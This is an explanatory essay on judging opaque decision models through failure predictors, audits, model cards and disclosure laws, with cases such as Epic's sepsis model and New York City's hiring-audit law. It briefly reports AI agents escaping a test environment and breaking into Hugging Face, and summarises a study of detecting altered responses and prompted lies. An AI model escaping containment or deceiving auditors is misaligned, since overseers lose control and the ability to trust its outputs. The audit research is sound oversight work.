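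One of the propensities measured is the tendency to answer questions without knowing the answer. This would matter to a bank whose model decides on incomplete applications instead of asking for the missing facts. On six existing benchmarks with 12 models, adding propensities raised the average AUC by a statistically significant 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the predictor. On familiar benchmarks it rose by only 0.0015, which could be chance. The improvement is small, but it came on unfamiliar questions, where prediction most needs improving.

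### Does the forecast hold for new kinds of case?

A validity predictor is itself a model trained on past cases, so it can fail outside its intended scope just as the base system can. On new benchmarks, the AUC of the embedding-based predictor for GPT-4o fell to 0.40, which means it usually ranked failures above successes, and a bank that relied on it would have automated the wrong cases. Even with demand ratings, the AUC for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Similarly, *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) found that forecasts of task difficulty for AI agents were reliable within familiar benchmarks, but that transferring them to unseen ones "remains an open problem".

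Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker forecasts for new tasks more to the data than to the method. Their questions came from only 20 benchmarks, many of which make quite different demands, so leaving one out can remove some kinds of demand from the predictor's training data. The data also contained few questions that were too hard for the best models. Zhou and colleagues hypothesise that if the training questions covered the whole range of demands efficiently, forecasts for any new task would be as good as those for familiar ones.

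The researchers haven't tested this. Eighteen scales with six levels each have about 100 trillion combinations, so no dataset could include them all. A dataset may not need to, because success usually falls as demands rise, and a predictor can fill in many of the gaps. The researchers also got comparable forecasts from just six of the scales, which have only 46,656 combinations.

This reply is more convincing for failures caused by difficult inputs than for failures caused by shortcuts. The pneumonia network relied on signs of which hospital an X-ray came from, and those signs have little to do with how hard the image is to read. A rater could add a scale for them, but only after somebody suspected the shortcut.

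High scores on a mixture of tasks may also be weak evidence of how well a predictor would work on one narrow job. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that a predictor using only fixed properties of coding tasks reached an AUC of 0.841 before the agent had started work. That is within the range for systems that monitor the agent closely, so much of their apparent skill may come from recognising hard tasks. Zhou and colleagues used questions ranging from reading comprehension to olympiad mathematics, which probably makes failures easier to predict than they would be among thousands of similar loan applications.

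A validity predictor also needs records of whether past outputs were right, which a bank lacks for the applicants it refused. A predictor trained on the bank's records could learn to predict bad loans and still be useless for predicting wrongful refusals.

A predictor may be more useful for recognising unusual cases than for forecasting results. In the earlier illustration, 2% of applicants were out of scope, and an opaque model could make up to about 2,100 severe errors per 100,000 decisions. If a predictor picked out 80% of those applicants and the bank sent them to staff, the model itself could make up to about 500. To check the 80% figure, the bank would need a sample of out-of-scope applications, but it wouldn't have to wait to see who repaid. It couldn't check the figure for kinds of applicant that nobody has thought of.

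### Handing cases to a person

When a predictor flags a likely failure, the system can abstain and the organisation can refer the case to a person. This helps if the person does better than the model, but it doesn't catch errors that the predictor rates as safe. In the table of 1,000 cases, two of the 400 decisions made with the highest confidence were wrong, and staff wouldn't have reviewed either one under any of those cut-offs.

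The person may not do better either, because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for everyone. XGBoost, for example, was also less accurate on the kidneys that the transparent models deferred. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites research suggesting that human oversight can create a "false sense of security". It also cites a finding that people's ratings of a question's difficulty predict language models' errors well, but that people make poor use of this when deciding which answers to reject. A bank could therefore show staff the predictor's warning and test whether they do better if they decide before seeing the model's answer.

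Abstention also disadvantages the applicant, who has to wait longer for staff to review the case. If nobody reviews it, the result is the same as a refusal. Where failures are concentrated in one group, such as the self-employed, that group faces most of the delays.

Referral also depends on having enough staff. If a recession raised the share of uncertain applications from 30% to 60%, the bank would need twice as many people to review them. Otherwise it would have to let the backlog grow or accept less certain cases, when its predictor's forecasts, based on better years, had become less reliable.

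## What can an audit establish when the model cannot be explained?

An employer that trains its own validity predictor is still judging its own model, but an audit can bring in someone else to judge it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit as a systematic evaluation of a system, often to determine whether it meets criteria set in advance. The auditor may work for the organisation, be an outsider it hires, or have no ties to it, like a regulator or a journalist. Auditors can measure how a model treats a set of cases without understanding the model. What else they can establish depends partly on their access level, meaning what the owner lets them see.

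### What auditors can see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box (outputs only) | The model's answers to cases the auditor submits | Test sets and searching for failures by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities or a few activations | Searches guided by how close the model is to changing its answer |
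| De facto white-box | The power to run any analysis on the full model, without copying it | Nearly everything in the next row |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to fine-tune | Faster searches for failures, interpretability methods, and fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Tracing problems to their source and designing better tests |

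An auditor who has the documents but can't run the model can't test a single case, so the last row is not simply a further step up. Goyal, Cen and Ho describe a similar situation in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The only outside investigation consisted of three researchers spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

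### A simple audit of outputs

Suppose an employer's hiring tool recommends 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men for interview. An auditor can divide the lower selection rate by the higher one to get the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{30\%}{50\%} = 0.6$$

The tool recommended women 60% as often as men. The auditor needs only the decisions and each candidate's sex to calculate this.

The ratio doesn't show why the rates differ. The men may have had more experience, or the tool may penalise career breaks, or it may respond to names. The auditor could check the last possibility by submitting the same résumés under different names, as in the hiring experiments on language models. The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks good employees, since a tool that chose candidates at random would have a ratio close to 1.

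With few candidates, the ratio is also imprecise. If the tool had recommended 6 of 20 women and 10 of 20 men, the ratio would still be 0.6, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 1.3. With 1,000 candidates of each sex, the interval would be about 0.54 to 0.67.

Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. The audit of 40 candidates does not show that the tool is unfair, but 40 candidates are also too few to show that it is fair. The result therefore depends on whether the law presumes the tool is fair until an auditor shows otherwise or requires the employer to show that it is fair, and statistics can't settle that choice.

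An overall ratio can also hide unequal treatment within each job. In this invented example, 100 women and 100 men apply for each of two jobs.

| Job | Women recommended | Men recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 30 | 50 | 0.6 |
| Office manager | 50 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Both jobs together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

Real tools may have similar problems. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

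A more thorough auditor could find such patterns without seeing inside the tool. Ajarra and Basu (2026) point out in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* that estimating one fairness figure gives little insight into which kinds of case produce the bias. In their method, the auditor chooses cases likely to be informative, compares the model's answers across groups, and reports where the differences are largest. This requires only the model's outputs, so some weaknesses of a simple ratio come from the choice of measure rather than from the auditor's limited access to the model.

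### Are outputs enough?

Casper and colleagues think that access to outputs alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. Nobody can test every possible input, so the auditor may never try the ones that cause rare failures. The auditor also can't study the parts of a system separately. For example, if a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it, and the outputs may not reveal which.

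An auditor with full access to a model can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would push the model towards a failure, and use the results to search for failures instead of guessing. Companies have argued against such access. Casper and colleagues cite Google's claim, made while lobbying the European Union in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

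Cen and Alur consider giving auditors access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, or the trained model itself. The first three don't determine how the finished model behaves, a problem known as underspecification. Auditors who can submit cases to the trained model and see its outputs are testing the actual system, so Cen and Alur treat this access as the minimum for a meaningful audit.

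An outputs-only audit also has practical advantages. The model's owner can keep its trade secrets, and a regulator can use the same test on models of very different designs. The auditor can also try situations that haven't arisen yet. Cen and Alur contrast this with auditing human recruiters, who would have to assess stacks of test applications and could hide their real preferences. But audited parties can game tests, so Cen and Alur overstate the case when they write that the results of an outputs-only audit are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice.

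The two positions are closer than they first appear. Cen and Alur acknowledge that outputs are not sufficient for every purpose, since they can't reveal what the developer intended or whether it followed good practice. They give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when ranking posts. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have led Facebook to reconsider the weighting.

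For a hiring tool with a narrow job, an auditor can use outputs to answer many of a regulator's likely questions about average treatment. Casper and colleagues have the stronger case when the concern is a rare and severe failure, because a random sample may never include one. But even if a search with full access finds no failures, the auditor can't put an upper limit on the failure rate, because the rule of three requires a random sample.

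Casper and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose what access they had and which methods they used. This is worth doing whichever side is right, because a finding of no problems is much weaker evidence when the auditor saw only the model's outputs.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tested how much each kind of resource helps an audit. They simulated audits by training a second neural network, called a probe, to audit a model. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was, which was their measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

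| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting an altered response | Detecting a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 large language models |
| Data | 4–100 queries per estimate | 1–1,400 queries per model | 100–3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500–200,000 | 500–100,000 | About 1,200–30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one internal layer |

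In the first task, the probe estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. A larger probe lowered the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, where 0.01 is one percentage point. More queries lowered it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. More access helped by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate them. (In the income experiments described earlier, richer outputs did reduce the number of people an auditor had to check, though not for every measure of fairness.)

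The second task simulated a dishonest owner. When the auditor submitted a case, the owner sometimes ran a similar case that got the opposite decision and reported that result instead. A probe given only the decisions did no better than guessing (AUC of about 0.50), regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a yes or no does not show which applicant it belongs to.

Access to the model's raw score raised the average AUC by 0.08. Access to the layer closest to the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input 0.05. With all of this access, the average AUC was about 0.69, so an auditor would often still be fooled. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model.

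The third task used recorded conversations with models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, which ranged from 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The prompts told the models either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if a model told to deceive gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. Access to the internal layer closest to the output raised the average AUC by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Without access to any internal layers, the AUC was 0.90 from 3,000 conversations. With access to one, it was 0.92 from 100 conversations and 0.98 from 3,000.

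These detectors worked much less well on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models lied by choosing a different answer under pressure, detectors for two of the models did no better than chance, and more access to the model sometimes made detection worse. Access was decisive for catching a familiar kind of lie, but auditors can't count on it to help as much with unforeseen behaviour.

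The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs, trained on synthetic data, so the results may not hold for a lender's model with hundreds of inputs. The probes also learned from more than 1,000 similar models for which the researchers knew the right answers, and no real auditor would have such a set. Other methods might achieve more with the same access. For example, an auditor who suspects altered responses could resubmit real customers' applications and compare the answers with the decisions those customers received.

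Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together. A company that won't reveal its model's internals could offer a fairness auditor more queries instead. This wouldn't work for the second task, where no number of yes-or-no answers helped.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have shown how much an audit can achieve by examining only a model's outputs. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which sells electronic health record software, released a proprietary model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

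Several hospitals, including the University of Michigan's in 2021, then compared the scores with what had happened to their own patients. They could tell without examining the model's inner workings that it performed worse than Epic's own tests had suggested. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside evaluations of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

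The audits could measure the shortfall but not fully explain it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one possible cause was that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions would partly reflect the doctor's own judgment. The first version was a form of logistic regression, so it was a black box mainly because Epic kept it secret.

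In 2022 Epic released a second version, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Each hospital can adjust it using its own records. Epic's tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, using scores it had produced in real time.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
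| Score cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the outside results were about as good as Epic's, and at two health systems they were better. The new version also did better everywhere than the old one, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The new version is harder to read but works better, so in this case reading the formula would have been a poor substitute for testing.

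The second row shows why each hospital still needs its own audit. If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's cut-off of 35, it would have caught far fewer cases than it expected. False alarms are also common. Over a four-hour period, staff would have to check between 24 and 69 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis.

The last row matters most for downside risk. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left patients who developed sepsis in that time out of the headline figures. Counting them as missed would lower the share of Michigan's sepsis cases that the model caught at that cut-off from 60% to about 42%, though doctors may have recognised sepsis in many of these patients without help.

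A published audit doesn't force anyone to stop using a model. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires bias audits of automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 5, 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool was audited within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

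The audit is close to the simple one described above. The city's rules require an independent auditor to calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. Cen and Alur note that the auditor may examine other features of the tool but doesn't have to. So an employer can comply without anyone checking whether the tool predicts job performance, or whether changing a candidate's name changes the result. The law's main duties don't require an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio.

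The rules about data create further gaps. Auditors normally have to use records of real candidates, which can sometimes come from other employers that use the same tool. Pooling these records could hide a problem at one employer, just as combining two jobs did in the example. Auditors are not allowed to guess a candidate's race or sex, so anyone who leaves the question blank drops out of the relevant calculation. If too few candidates remain, the auditor can use test data, but the rules give little guidance on how to create it. They also require enough data to be "statistically significant" without defining the term.

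Many tools may not need an audit under New York City's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer says that its recruiters weigh a score equally with an interview, the score probably falls outside the law. The employer initially decides whether the law applies, and outsiders can't easily check that decision.

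The New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in the latest official review, which was published in December 2025 and covered July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had examined 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

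DCWP also relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Even a working hotline would probably miss many violations, because a candidate who never receives the required notice may not know that the employer used a tool.

These failures had little to do with the models' opacity, and explaining the models would not have helped the department avoid them. The companies' audit summaries were public, and the Comptroller's staff found the potential problems by reading them more carefully than the department had.

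According to DLA Piper, DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Most of the agency priorities it describes concern consumer issues such as pricing and subscriptions, so it isn't clear how much of the extra effort will go into overseeing hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

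Since January 2026, Illinois human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI for such decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An employer there therefore can't meet its obligations just by publishing a ratio.

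## What does documentation tell a reviewer, and what must be disclosed?

Reviewers who can't follow how a model works can still learn from its documentation what the developers built it for and how they tested it. This partly makes up for not understanding the model, because reviewers can recognise cases outside its scope, even though the model is no more explainable than before. For example, if the documentation shows that a bank tested its lending model only on salaried employees, a reviewer might send a freelance musician's application to staff.

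### Four kinds of document

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet describes why the data was collected, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, who is in it, what is missing, and which uses to avoid. The gaps and oddities matter most for downside risk. A datasheet for the chest X-rays used to train the pneumonia network could have listed the very different pneumonia rates at the two hospital systems, and an engineer who saw them might have suspected the shortcut.

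A model card describes a finished model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, with fields for intended and out-of-scope uses, test data, caveats, and results broken down by group and by combinations of groups.

A system card covers a whole product, such as a chatbot with its filters and monitoring. Developers of large language models often publish one with a new release and include the results of tests for dangerous abilities. A company that rents the model without the filters can't assume those results apply to its own product.

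Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete and publish before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. The questions cover how long the effects of a decision last, whether they are reversible, whether the algorithm is a trade secret and whether it is hard to explain. The answers produce an impact score, which places the system in one of four levels. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions may reduce the impact score by 15%.

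Suppose a benefits system scores 58%, which puts it in level III (51% to 75%), where a person must make the final decision. With enough precautions, its score falls to about 49%, which puts it in level II, where the system may make the final decision. Since the department fills in the form itself, it can remove an important safeguard by describing other safeguards on paper. The score measures how much harm a wrong decision could do, so the department still needs tests to find out how often the system is wrong.

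### A card for a lending model

This is an invented model card, shortened to the fields that bear on downside risk.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Unsecured loans of up to €20,000 to salaried employees |
| Out-of-scope uses | Self-employed applicants; mortgages; setting interest rates |
| Training data | 180,000 loans from 2016 to 2021; no refused applicants |
| Test data | 3,000 loans from 2022, followed for three years |
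| Average result | Wrong about repayment in 4% of cases |
| Worst group | Wrong in 11% of 210 cases with under a year of credit history |
| Severe errors | No loss above €15,000; 95% upper bound of 0.1% |
| Known failure | Overestimates risk after parental leave |
| Not tested | A recession; applicants whose credit history is abroad |

A reviewer can learn a lot from this without seeing the model. The 0.1% bound applies only to salaried people who received loans, so it doesn't cover wrongful refusals. The 11% figure comes from only 210 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 16%. A nurse who has just moved from Brazil is salaried and so within the intended use, but the last row is a reason to send her application to staff. If the developer had left out that row, the model would look safer than it is.

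A document can list only the failures that somebody looked for. If the researchers who built the pneumonia network in the 1990s had written a model card, they would have listed the asthma problem but not the chest pain problem, which they hadn't found yet. A long list of known failures may therefore be a sign of careful testing, and a short one may mean that the developer hardly tested the model.

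### How complete are the documents?

In a 2024 survey, Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. They were least likely to complete the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact, so the cards tended to lack the information a reviewer of downside risk needs most. Many of these models were probably never meant for consequential decisions, and a bank's vendor may document its models more fully.

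The largest developers also leave out a lot. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their general-purpose models. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the average was 37 in the first edition in 2023. The average rose to 58 in 2024 but fell to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

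The fall probably overstates how much companies changed. The 2025 edition included new questions and scored some companies for the first time. The 2024 average may also have been too high, because the researchers contacted 19 developers and scored only the 14 that provided reports. Even so, 40 out of 100 is low for companies whose models others build on.

The 2025 index found that companies tend to disclose the results of tests for abilities and risks, but that outsiders often can't reproduce the tests. Few companies report how much their test questions overlap with the training data. If the questions were in a model's training data, a good score is very weak evidence of how it will handle new ones.

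### Reasons for a US credit refusal

For decades, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B have required a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or to explain how to get them. Citing "internal standards" is not specific enough.

The regulation's official commentary includes a method for finding the principal reasons for a decision made with a scoring system. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The table applies this method to the applicant with 35 points in the earlier scorecard example, using invented averages.

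| Factor | Applicant | Average among those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 40 | 30 | +10 |
| Age of account | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Recent house move | −15 | −3 | −12 |
| Total | 35 | 41 | −6 |

The bank would report the house move first and the age of the account second. Anyone with the scorecard and the averages could check this order. A neural network doesn't assign points to each factor, so the bank would have to estimate each factor's contribution with a method such as SHAP, and the order of the reasons might change when the bank retrained the model.

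The commentary also lets a lender name a factor, such as "length of residence," without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. A notice like this can at least help someone spot a wrong address in their file.

### What an explanation must contain in the EU

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken EU data protection law by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The Austrian court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the EU's highest court what the company had to do in practice.

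The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in February 2025. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's summary of the ruling, describes two requirements. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The explanation must also enable them to challenge the decision. The court suggested that a company could tell people how much the result would have changed with different data, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. It added that handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible.

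This is a sensible standard because it rules out both secrecy and the disclosure of unreadable weights. A short scorecard with the applicant's own points filled in would probably meet it. A list of Shapley values might not, since it may not show whether the house move changed the decision. A counterfactual may give the applicant good grounds to challenge the refusal, depending on the type of error.

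The court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold an explanation. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude the right to an explanation in every case where a trade secret is involved.

The EU's AI Act adds further duties for high-risk systems, which include those used in credit assessment, employment and education.

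| Article | Who provides the information | Who receives it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Developer | Regulators | Purpose, design, training data, test results, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable risks |
| 13 | Developer | Organisation using the system | Purpose, accuracy, known or foreseeable conditions that could lead to harm, help with interpreting outputs |
| 86 | Organisation using the system | Affected person, on request | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |

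The instructions for use under Article 13 resemble a compulsory model card. They must cover foreseeable problems as well as known ones, so a developer must disclose an obvious risk even if it chose not to test for it.

These duties are not yet in force for most lenders and employers. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers credit assessment. The right in Article 86 depends on the same list of high-risk systems, so people probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either.

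Until then, people can still use the data protection right that the Austrian customer invoked, but it mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person relies on a system's output.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) reports that the legislature dropped mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care. The old law would have required companies to repeat the impact assessments every year. The new law also doesn't require bias audits like New York City's.

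The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from January 1, 2027. It covers education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, with exemptions for many insurers, health care organisations and medical devices. A system falls under the law if its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in the decision.

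| Who must provide it | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, instructions for monitoring and human review | When supplying the system |
| Vendor | Notice of important updates | Within a reasonable time |
| Company using the system | Notice that it uses the system | Before the decision |
| Company using the system | Plain description of the decision, the system's role and the person's rights | Within 30 days of an adverse decision |
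| Company using the system | A way to correct wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable | When the person asks after an adverse decision |

The vendor must disclose only "known" limitations, and the law doesn't require it to look for others. A vendor that tests its model only on salaried employees can truthfully report no known problems with freelancers. Impact assessments would at least have required the companies using these systems to ask about such problems every year.

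The bill requires a description of the system's role in an adverse decision but does not explicitly require the reasons for the result. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) would go further, requiring a company to disclose the principal reasons, any inference or score behind them, and any fact that led to automatic refusal. For example, a landlord who demanded a larger deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100 would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. A company that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would be breaking the law.

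This could cause trouble for companies that copy a language model's stated reasons into their letters. Those reasons can leave out what changed the decision, as they did in the hiring experiments on race and gender, so a letter could be specific and easy to read but still wrong.

The draft rules are also less demanding in some ways than they sound, because "credit score and length of employment" would count as a specific reason without any indication of how much each mattered. The department revised the draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26, and the attorney general has until January 1 to adopt final rules.

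The start of enforcement is less certain. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), this was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under a December 2025 executive order. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the attorney general agreed not to enforce the old law or its replacement until the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI has 28 days after the final rules to file. But the pause could be shorter, because in the joint motion that StateScoop (2026) quotes, the attorney general ruled out enforcement only until the rulemaking ended.

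Once enforcement begins, only the attorney general can bring a case under the new law, though refused applicants can still use Colorado's anti-discrimination law. Until 2030, a company that can fix a violation normally gets 60 days to do so before the attorney general brings a case.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they give people more information than Colorado's, including how the system processed their data to produce its output. But they apply in a much narrower range of cases. They cover only larger businesses and those that handle or sell a lot of personal data, and only systems that make a decision without meaningful human involvement.

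### Who explains a vendor's model?

An employer that rents a hiring tool has to tell rejected candidates what the tool did, but often only the vendor can inspect how it works. The August draft would not excuse employers who lack this information. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that employers could not use a tool in Colorado if its vendor couldn't supply the principal reasons for an individual result.

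Under the bill, a vendor must give employers the information they reasonably need for their notices, or tell them that it is withholding something. The August draft would also require a company that builds a product on someone else's model to obtain the original developer's documents and pass them on. But the vendor's duties apply only if it sold, configured or advertised the system for consequential decisions. If an employer decides on its own to rank candidates with a general-purpose chatbot, it may owe them an explanation even though the chatbot's developer has no duty to give the employer any information.

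Documentation also affects who is liable for harm. In discrimination cases under Colorado law, a vendor is liable only if the customer used the system in a way that the vendor intended, documented, advertised or agreed to. This gives vendors a reason to describe the intended scope narrowly. A narrow description is useful to a reviewer if it reflects what the vendor tested, but much less so if the vendor excluded difficult cases to avoid liability and still sells the tool to customers outside that scope. The law limits this tactic by also considering how the vendor advertised and configured the system.

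The Austrian case suggests a better arrangement. The phone company refused the customer, but Dun & Bradstreet, which had calculated the score and could see how it was produced, had to provide the explanation. A complete explanation may need both companies, because a rule that always put this duty on the vendor would miss whatever staff at the company using the score added to the decision.

Under Guideline E-23 on model risk, which takes effect on May 1, 2027, Canada's bank regulator expects banks and insurers to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each and document its uses and limitations. The guideline covers AI models and vendors' products, and unlike the US guidance, SR 26-2, it does not exclude generative AI. This responsibility seems reasonable for a bank, which has more bargaining power with vendors than a small employer does.

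### The case for lighter duties

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, thinks Colorado's rules are still too burdensome. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that the state has published no estimate of their cost. The October draft would require companies to name each source of personal data, such as a particular data broker, and it presumes that they know where their vendors got the data. Crenshaw considers this unworkable for companies with many suppliers and wants them to report only categories, such as "public records".

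Crenshaw is right that a company can't name a source its vendor won't reveal. But an applicant whose file contains somebody else's criminal conviction needs to know which database to correct, and "public records" wouldn't identify it. The vendor could name its sources, and the bill arguably already requires it to.

Crenshaw also argues that disclosing scores could help fraudsters and let rivals work out how a model operates. The bill already exempts disclosures that would compromise legally required fraud-prevention programmes. The concern about rivals is most plausible for a short scorecard, which they could reconstruct from a modest number of scores. A rule protecting companies from such copying might make them more willing to use transparent models, but publishing the scorecard, as SCHUFA did, would serve applicants better.

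Another dispute is about when a system has influenced a decision. The October draft would presume influence if the decision-maker saw an output about the individual and reached a result consistent with it. Crenshaw correctly replies that agreement doesn't show influence. If a recruiter and a tool each independently rejected 80% of candidates, they would still agree on about 68% of them. But a company could rebut the presumption with evidence that staff reviewed substantial information independently. Only the company has those records, so it makes sense to ask the company for them. Without a presumption, employers could escape the law by saying that a human made the decision, much as they can in New York City.

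Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the October draft a positive step but told the hearing that companies could still use many of its provisions to avoid responsibility. Yet some advocates accepted the narrower law. The ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition testified for the bill at an earlier hearing (Colorado General Assembly, 2026).

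The strongest argument for dropping impact assessments is that they can become expensive paperwork. A company can complete one every year without running any new tests, and Canada's scoring system shows how well-written answers can earn a better score. If Colorado had to choose between requiring an assessment that nobody reads and requiring an explanation for each refused applicant, the explanation would probably do more good.

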